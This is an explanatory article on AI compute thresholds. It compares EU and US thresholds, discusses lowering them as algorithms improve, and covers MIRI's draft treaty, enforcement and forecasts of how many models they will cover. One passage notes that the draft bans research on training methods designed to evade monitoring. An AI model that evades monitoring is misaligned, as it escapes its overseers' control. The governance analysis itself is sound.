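# Lowering AI Compute Thresholds as Algorithms Improve

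## What a training-compute threshold is and why its meaning changes

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI developer or forbids the training altogether. Because algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year, so some proposals would lower the threshold over time. People disagree over whether lowering it is a correction that keeps the rule aimed at the same kind of model or a broken promise to developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

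### Training compute and why regulators chose it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

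Regulators want to find models that are capable enough to be dangerous. The most direct way would be to list the dangerous capabilities and test for them, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of capabilities even for the simpler task of deciding which models count as general-purpose, because such models do too many different things. Compute, by contrast, combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily.

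Developers can also estimate training compute before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. A large training run ties up thousands of chips, so the developer has to budget its compute in advance. Recital 112 of the AI Act relies on this, and the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

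A compute threshold is also hard to cheat. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while leaving its real abilities intact, but cutting the training compute with the same algorithm produces a worse model. Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic 2024 rental price for chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms without having to define a small firm.

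Training compute is harder to count in practice. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's parameters, and both have trouble with complex architectures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that existing regimes have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report.

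People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run on broad data, because the evidence linking compute to performance concerns that stage. The AI Act includes all compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including compute for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating synthetic data. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, yet improvements made after pre-training could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

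### From compute to risk

Regulators care about risk, and training compute is only indirectly related to it. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is the amount of error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to make a model more capable at real tasks. Greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to someone with bad intentions and because people rely on it more heavily. All three relationships are correlations, and each is imprecise for different reasons.

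The link from compute to loss is the tightest. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. But these laws are observations about past models, and they describe a given architecture and training method. A better method gives a lower loss with the same compute.

The relationship between loss and capability is less smooth. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often the measure that matters, since a nearly right answer is still wrong. On some tasks, larger models have done worse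 than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them further.

Risk also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of the people who would misuse it, whether the model helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. They conclude that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" but still the best available way to identify models worth a closer look. The proxy is weakest for specialised models. AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters far more.

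### The main thresholds and what they trigger

The lowest of the main thresholds is the EU's 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about this much compute. The threshold applies to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text, but it is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, while a model below the threshold that is competent at a wide range of tasks does. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. When the Commission's guidelines appeared in July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the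 research organisation Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 possibly above it.

The duties become heavier at 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore classes it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can challenge the presumption but must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model off the list. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The amendment of the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that it left the rules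 for general-purpose models running as planned.

The American threshold was higher and triggered lighter requirements. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked it when he took office.

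### Filters and prohibitions

All of these thresholds are initial filters. When a model crosses one, somebody has to examine it, and the findings determine what happens next. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is too crude a measure to justify more than this, apart from a few precautions that a developer may drop if they turn out to be unnecessary. As a rule of thumb, they suggest higher thresholds for stricter requirements.

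A prohibition works differently, because no later step can correct a mistake. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. It separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and regulate it from 10^25. One by Scher would forbid it above 10^24 and regulate it from 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid it above 10^25, the level at which the EU only begins closer scrutiny.

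The effect of lowering a threshold depends on whether it serves as a filter or a prohibition. If a filter falls by a factor of ten, more developers have to run evaluations and file reports, some of them for harmless models. If a prohibition falls by the same factor, it becomes illegal to train a whole range of models, including harmless ones. An error of the same size does far more harm with a prohibition, and an argument for lowering a filter does not automatically justify lowering a prohibition.

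### Two trends that pull the line in opposite directions

A fixed threshold changes its meaning for two separate reasons, which are easy to run together because both make AI cheaper.

One reason a threshold's meaning changes is that algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields, improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to state this improvement, as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or as a rise in the capability that a fixed amount of compute yields. Published estimates of the fall range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At the low end of that range, a capability that first needed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A run that uses just under 10^25 FLOP after two years yields a capability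 that would have taken about 9 × 10^25 with the original methods, a figure called its effective compute. Models just below the unchanged European threshold are then about as capable as those the American order was written to cover.

The other is price-performance, the amount of compute a given sum buys. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, or about 40% a year. Over the same period, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so most of the growth must have come from bigger budgets. Bigger budgets and cheaper compute push more models past a fixed threshold. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had been officially reported above 10^25 FLOP, though outside estimates put perhaps a handful of others above it. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers'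 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

Price-performance affects who can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but not what that model can do. Heim and Koessler stress this distinction because the AI Act does not make it. Both Article 51 and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* list "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to adjust the threshold, as if both called for the same adjustment. If hardware efficiency here means cheaper compute, Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to mark a level of capability. Cheaper compute is at most a reason to raise it to keep the number of regulated firms manageable, which would mean accepting more risk.

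Keeping the threshold up to date could fairly mean holding constant either the capability it marks or its distance from the frontier, the most capable models of the day. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a level that moves with the field. On that reading, the threshold marks a distance from the frontier. Suppose that the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year while algorithms improve threefold a year. Over two years, a threshold that stays a fixed distance below the largest run would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that marks a fixed capability would fall from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving the two more than a hundredfold apart.

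### What a promise to open developers depends on

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Once they are released, nobody can recall the copies, so the compute threshold in force on the day of release matters more for these models than for those a company keeps on its own servers. A company that offers its model only as a service can add safeguards or withdraw it if the rules change.

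Many people who favour open release accept conditional openness, the position that publication should be free below some level of dangerous capability and restricted above it. The AI Act contains a mild version. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, on certain conditions, from the duty to keep documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on the model. The exemption ends when the model is classed as posing systemic risk, usually because its training passed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that also triggers a duty to report the model.

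A training-compute threshold can be understood in two ways. It may let developers publish any model trained with less than a fixed amount of compute, or it may be meant to limit capability, with compute standing in for a level of danger that is harder to measure. The two readings agree when the law is written, but they diverge as algorithms improve, and no regulator can then keep both. Suppose a developer plans an open release trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. A year later, after a threefold gain in efficiency, the regulator lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can correctly say that the plan was within the rules when the work began, but the regulator can correctly answer that the finished model matches what 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a year earlier, which was over the threshold even then.

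## The case for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve

The argument for lowering a compute threshold has three premises: the law is meant to cover models with dangerous capabilities, it uses training compute only as a proxy for those capabilities, and each operation yields more capability as algorithms improve. If all three are true, a fixed threshold corresponds to an ever higher level of capability, and regulators can keep that level constant only by lowering the threshold.

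Supporters of the argument acknowledge that compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers think AI far smarter than people could plausibly cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that, so they use compute as an "available proxy".

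Their commentary cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for writing a number into an agreement. The comparison also shows why compute is harder to regulate. A cap on explosive yield limits the effect itself, however well the warhead is designed. A cap on training compute is more like a limit on the plutonium in each bomb, which allows larger explosions as designs improve.

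### What the formula holds constant

Let T0 be the threshold when the law takes effect, and let g be the yearly efficiency factor, so that g = 3 means a given capability needs a third as much compute each year. After t years, a run of T operations has an effective compute of T × g^t. To keep the effective compute at the threshold equal to T0, the regulator has to set

T(t) = T0 / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the threshold falls 243-fold in five years. The formula holds constant the capability of the best model a developer can train without crossing the threshold, but the number of developers covered, the gap between the threshold and the largest training runs, and the cost of reaching the threshold can still change.

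The cost of a run at the threshold falls faster than the threshold itself, because compute also gets cheaper. If g is 3 and price-performance rises by 40% a year, that cost drops about 4.2-fold each year. Heim and Koessler's figure for a run at the European threshold is $7 million, so a run at the lowered threshold would cost about $400,000 two years later. Under the formula, universities and small firms would gradually lose the protection that a high threshold gives them.

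The formula also relies on a single, steady g, although estimates run from 3 to 60 and progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. A threshold that fell on a fixed schedule would lag behind a jump like that. The formula also assumes that a given capability is equally dangerous every year, which some critics dispute.

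### From a moving ceiling to a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a falling limit on training compute before the EU or the United States had adopted any compute threshold. His TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) responded to an open letter that proposed a six-month pause. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It would include a ceiling on training compute that also applied to governments and militaries and would move "downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not give a starting figure or a rate of decrease.

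The moving ceiling is necessary because the moratorium is meant to last decades. At g = 3, algorithmic progress would let developers get only 1.7 times as much out of a fixed compute ceiling after six months. Over thirty years at the same rate, the formula would divide the ceiling by about 2 × 10^14. A ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP would end near 5 × 10^9 FLOP, which a laptop can perform in well under a second. Algorithms are unlikely to improve that fast for that long, but a ban of that length needs more than a falling ceiling.

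Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would use hardware tracking, export controls and limits built into chips to stop training above a threshold. They expect better architectures and training techniques to make any fixed threshold obsolete, so they want a panel of experts to revise it. The panel would give new models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed, so it would not have to forecast g.

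Al Ramiah and colleagues refuse to let the same kind of test trigger a pause directly, because a test can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of. This is compatible with using tests to recalibrate the threshold, which only requires showing that a new model matches an older one, not that either is safe. The weakness is that the panel learns about an efficiency gain only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. If that model is already dangerous, the correction comes too late, so the panel would have to track efficiency on weaker models and extrapolate. The proposal adds a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise, but leaves open which tests to use.

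The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. The draft would also forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement, since many of their weights are already public.

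Such a buffer amounts to lowering the threshold in advance. Suppose that models become dangerous at D operations with the algorithms available when the agreement begins. A fixed limit of T0 keeps developers below the danger level for log(D/T0) / log(g) years. If D were 10^26, a limit of 10^24 would last a little over four years at g = 3 and less than fourteen months at g = 60. Nobody knows D, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason to start low.

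Their draft also has a procedure for lowering the threshold. A Coalition Technical Body would test models trained within the permitted range to find out what a given amount of compute can now produce, then propose new thresholds. If waiting posed a security risk, its Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member would have a veto, and the only members at first would be the United States and China. The treaty by Miotti and Wasil, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would have its parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

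For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft would also allow only techniques on an approved list. Developers limited to older methods would not benefit from newer algorithms, so the list would keep g close to 1 for every run that inspectors see. The threshold would then need to fall only to offset new methods that developers use in spite of the list or that the body approves.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, another MIRI researcher, considers a ban like the one in the MIRI draft and writes that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below the limit, "the threshold must be lowered". He includes models that could cause catastrophic harm themselves, help build harmful successors, or be modified to do either.

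Barnett argues for acting early because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police every small cluster able to run it, and no state can yet prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Lowering the threshold too late could therefore be an irreversible mistake, whereas a government can raise a limit that turns out too strict. Barnett adds that no reliable signal marks the last safe moment, so he advises governments to act conservatively. But if nobody can tell where the danger begins, uncertainty alone can't justify stopping at 10^24 rather than 10^23.

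### A lower ban and a lower reporting line

Yudkowsky, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, and Barnett all have in mind a ban on training above the threshold. Barnett notes that the measures he describes are less useful to governments that would accept much weaker assurance, such as legal liability or companies' own safety reports. So the most forceful demands for a falling threshold come from people who want a ban, the policy under which each reduction has the greatest downside.

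A limit lowered by the formula forbids the same capabilities every year only where algorithms improve at the rate g, which is an average drawn mostly from language models. If methods for training driving systems or medical models improve more slowly, a limit that falls at the language-model rate bans driving and medical models that were legal the year before. The MIRI draft deals with this by letting the technical body exempt safe activities, including some runs above the limit. Yudkowsky would consider at most one exemption, for systems trained only on biology, and would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

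Enforcement adds to the cost. A reporting rule mostly needs developers to estimate their own compute and submit a form. The MIRI draft needs much more:

- American and Chinese inspectors, physically present, would have to approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP.
- Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA) and move it into declared facilities.
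- Against a suspected violator, states could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy AI hardware.

Yudkowsky's essay likewise calls for a willingness to bomb a "rogue datacenter". Lowering the threshold of such a ban brings more laboratories within reach of these measures, including some whose work is harmless.

A reporting rule could compensate for better algorithms more gently by adjusting the threshold for each developer. The revoked American order applied a threshold of 10^26 operations to everyone. A regulator could instead treat that figure as the compute that standard methods need to reach a worrying capability. A firm using standard methods would report at 10^26, while one whose methods were four times as efficient would report at 2.5 × 10^25. This would cover developers who can reach that capability with less compute, without burdening those who gained nothing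 from the new techniques.

Regulators rarely have the information they would need to adjust the threshold. Firms guard the efficiency of their methods as a trade secret, and regulators would also have to predict the compute needed for each level of capability and revise the baseline as better techniques became standard. A reporting rule may not be worth that effort, particularly if it is meant to track whichever models are most powerful at the time. A single number is easier to enforce, and if it is slightly outdated, the government misses some reports. Adjustment matters more for a ban, because an outdated ban allows the training it was meant to prevent.

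### Where the threshold outruns enforcement

A ban has to cover every cluster capable of breaking it, and the formula makes this harder each year. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, working at a realistic but optimistic rate, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, enough to break the ban.

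That margin shrinks as the limit falls. The same cluster could break the ban after 73 days at a limit of 10^23, and after about a week at 10^22. To keep the two-year margin, the largest unmonitored cluster has to shrink at the same rate as the limit. With g = 3, it goes from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

The threshold would eventually fall too low for inspectors to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult, so their own limit of 16 chips would already be hard to enforce. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and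 consider it morally undesirable to try. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett similarly says that regulation through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

A state could reach that limit sooner by splitting a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect violators to do this covertly, combining facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. One remedy is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. This would make joint training inefficient but still let the chips run language models. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in algorithms and distributed training would make many verification methods hard to protect against cheating.

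Once the threshold falls below the smallest cluster that inspectors can find, lowering it further does not restrain anyone who intends to break the rule. A government that still wants to hold capability constant has to stop g from growing.

### Whether a compute cap would slow the algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a strict enough cap might by itself slow algorithmic progress. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. Where an innovation's original publication gave enough detail, he estimated the total operations used in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under caps of various sizes.

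Even severe caps would have left about half of the 36 algorithmic advances possible, whether the limit was the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could verify them without training a whole model. Some of these nine needed many chips at once, so a hardware cap would affect them more. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many processors, used negligible compute but about 50,000 trillion operations per second of hardware capacity.

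A ban on large runs would have done little to stop the invention of the transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, including the experiments in which they removed components to see which ones mattered. That total is 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. Barnett's caps are also stricter than an ordinary training threshold, because they limit everything a researcher computes over a period or the hardware the researcher may own, while a threshold on individual runs would allow any number of small experiments.

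The study could understate or overstate the effect of a cap. It counts only published experiments, omitting failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed innovations at larger scale, so a cap might have blocked more than the figures suggest. But researchers under a cap would try to use less compute, and Barnett thinks this makes his estimates overstate its effect. The study also gives every innovation equal weight, so a cap that allowed half of them could have allowed much more or much less than half of the progress. Finally, it leaves out improvements made after pre-training and anything that companies kept secret.

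Among algorithmic innovations that need a significant amount of compute, the amount used is growing by about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median such innovation will take about 10^24 operations, and a cap around that level might then slow algorithmic progress. Barnett concludes that, for now, caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically and would have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. He also infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for it. A country that stopped developing new algorithms could therefore still have to lower its threshold because of methods published elsewhere.

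### Restricting research as well as compute

The MIRI draft would also restrict research on methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to train it, on training methods designed to evade monitoring, and on the design of better AI chips. States could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach the research it prohibits outright. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain free. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here because limiting only compute or only algorithms would let capabilities keep growing through the other. If g stays at 1 in the formula, the threshold can stay at T0.

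They point to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has classified information about atomic weapons as soon as anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. For verification, they rely on the small size of the field, estimating that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on a wholly different approach to AI would be harder to detect, because it might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

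*The Closing Window* judges that a government would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett lists several ways these restrictions could fail. Researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state might deny inspectors access to classified programmes, leaving its rivals unable to rule out secret work. The restrictions would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, because those systems could find better algorithms by running on existing chips, without a new training run for a lower threshold to catch.

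## The case for holding the threshold or raising it

Lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve keeps it at the same level of capability. Many supporters of compute thresholds instead want them to give early warning of dangers that no model has posed before. They expect those dangers to appear first in the largest models, so they would have regulators test each new generation of large models and leave smaller ones alone. A threshold with this purpose has to rise as training runs grow.

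### Why new dangers would appear at the frontier

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. He questioned whether compute should decide which models a law covers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon afterwards, defends thresholds as a way to find "anticipated" risks. These come from capabilities that current models lack but the next ones may have, such as the ability to give an amateur real help with a bioweapon.

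The essay notes that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Leading companies plan to keep scaling, so dangerous new capabilities will probably appear first in training runs larger than any before. The essay therefore recommends that a regulator set the threshold just above the current generation and test every model that crosses it. In 2024 that meant a threshold above GPT-4 and below the expected size of GPT-5. Competing companies tend to release models of similar size and ability at around the same time, which makes it practical to test a whole generation together. The regulator would restrict a model only if the test results justified it, and would raise the threshold again if the testers found nothing dangerous.

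Heim and Koessler also classify thresholds by their distance from the frontier. When they wrote in 2024, a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would have covered only models beyond the frontier, where unprecedented dangers are most likely. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would have also covered models at the frontier, and they call anything lower "very cautious". The American order set its threshold in the first range, and the EU set its threshold in the second. Regulators can keep a threshold at the same distance from the frontier only by raising it as the largest training runs grow.

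All this assumes that the largest developers stay ahead even though training a given model gets cheaper for everyone. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how that can happen. As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance each year (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect), which benefits the developer with the largest budget too.

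Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reach at first, and this cost falls 4.2-fold a year because algorithms become three times as efficient and each dollar buys 40% more compute. Through the access effect, a company with $6 million can reach the capability within two years, and a university group with $100,000 can reach it in just under five. Through the performance effect, a developer that keeps spending $100 million can, after two years, train a model that would have cost about $1.8 billion at the start. The large developer is therefore the first to discover any capabilities beyond the one that smaller developers have just reached.

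In practice, leading companies have also increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies have also become reluctant to publish their best algorithms, which slows everyone else down. Their lead can shrink where performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since. If a dangerous capability has a ceiling like this, small developers eventually match the leaders.

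Specialised models are a clear exception to the claim that dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. But lowering the general threshold wouldn't do much about them either, because a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold a year would take more than ten years to reach 10^20.

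### Raising a precautionary threshold

Regulators may also set a threshold low because they don't know which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that governments impose duties on large models because those models might be risky. They expect a threshold meant to detect when models reach a certain level of risk to rise as people learn more. A government that starts at 10^25 FLOP and finds nothing worrying in the models it examines can spend its time better on larger ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise suggests that regulators could raise or abolish a threshold if models at that level prove safe or if adequate protection against them becomes available.

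However, the evidence from such tests goes out of date. A clean result at 10^26 FLOP applies to models built with the methods of the time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years later matches what 9 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced at the time of the tests, a level nobody has tested. The old result then covers only runs of up to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Testing can give regulators reason to raise a precautionary threshold, while algorithmic progress gives them reason to lower it, and the right direction depends on which is faster. Suppose that over two years testers show that models with ten times the effective compute of those already cleared are harmless, while algorithms improve ninefold. The two changes almost cancel out, and the regulator can leave the threshold where it is. If testers stop clearing more capable models while algorithms keep improving, the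 regulator has to start lowering the threshold.

Regulators also need to know how much they can trust an evaluation that finds no dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler note that it's hard to prove a model lacks a capability, and that small changes in prompt wording can produce very different answers. Pilz and colleagues add that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. Because developers can also improve a model after pre-training, Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of perhaps a factor of ten to allow for future improvement techniques. A regulator who wants to raise the threshold should first reduce the proposed figure by that buffer.

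The argument for raising the threshold no longer applies once testers find a dangerous capability. The regulator then has some idea of how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous, and better algorithms will reduce that amount. Transformer's rule likewise allows the regulator to raise the threshold only if tests at the current level find nothing dangerous.

### The burden of regulation and the dilemma it creates

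Developers have to pay for evaluations of each model above the threshold, and officials have to spend time checking those evaluations. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. If the threshold rises slowly, only a handful of the largest companies have to comply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a similar point about regulators. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article was written, and it held that models of that size had not yet posed extreme risks.

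As algorithms improve, lowering the threshold keeps the same capabilities under supervision, but it also brings in startups and academics who could not have afforded to reach the old one. Heim and Koessler therefore treat algorithmic progress as an argument for both raising and lowering the threshold, and they credit this "regulatory dilemma" to the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock.

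*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) examines legal rules that rely on a proxy, such as compute, that stops matching the rule's purpose. It concludes that a rule with a compute threshold will probably become "both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after being implemented". Winter and Bullock attribute the overinclusiveness to cheaper compute, which lets more developers cross a fixed threshold, and the underinclusiveness to better algorithms, which make models below the threshold more capable.

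Whether the rule becomes overinclusive depends on its purpose. A startup that cheaply trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will get one at least as capable as a model that a giant company trained with the same compute in 2023. If lawmakers chose the threshold to identify dangerous capabilities, they have no reason to exempt the startup just because it paid less, unless those capabilities have become less dangerous. If they chose it partly to spare small firms, the rule now covers firms it was meant to exempt. The dilemma arises because lawmakers want one threshold to serve both purposes.

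Accepting more risk to reduce the burden may be reasonable if regulators have so many files to read that they miss the important ones. That depends on how many models they will have to review.

### How many models a fixed threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the European threshold, by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). They started from Epoch AI's dataset of notable models and modelled several scenarios for how future releases will be spread across levels of training compute. In their forecast, each year adds more models above a fixed threshold than the year before.

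Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, price-performance and run length, then assumes that the sizes of other models will be distributed below it as they have been since 2010. In its median projection, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP grows from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. That is about 20 new models in 2026, 50 in 2027 and an average of nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029.

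Epoch AI's projections for the number of models above 10^26 by 2030 vary widely, from 61 in its conservative scenario, where spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, to 528 in its aggressive scenario, where that cluster costs $1 trillion. Even 61 would be a large increase from February 2025, when xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10^26.

These forecasts could understate the regulators' workload. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and for thresholds well below the frontier it thinks the full number could easily be four times as high. It also counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a further-trained version of V3, as one model. A law that treated them separately would give regulators more files to review. But 235 models wouldn't mean 235 newly regulated firms, since one company may train several models a year.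 It may also reuse much of its testing and paperwork across them.

Epoch AI concludes that governments with fixed thresholds will have to expand their capacity to regulate or raise the thresholds over time. Hiring more staff is a serious option if crossing the threshold leads only to reports and tests. A few hundred models over several years is a lot for a small office, but a government may be able to handle them.

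### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

Legislators could avoid repeatedly revising the threshold by defining it relative to the frontier. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold from 2025 to 2028.

| Threshold | Forecast | Models covered |
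|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
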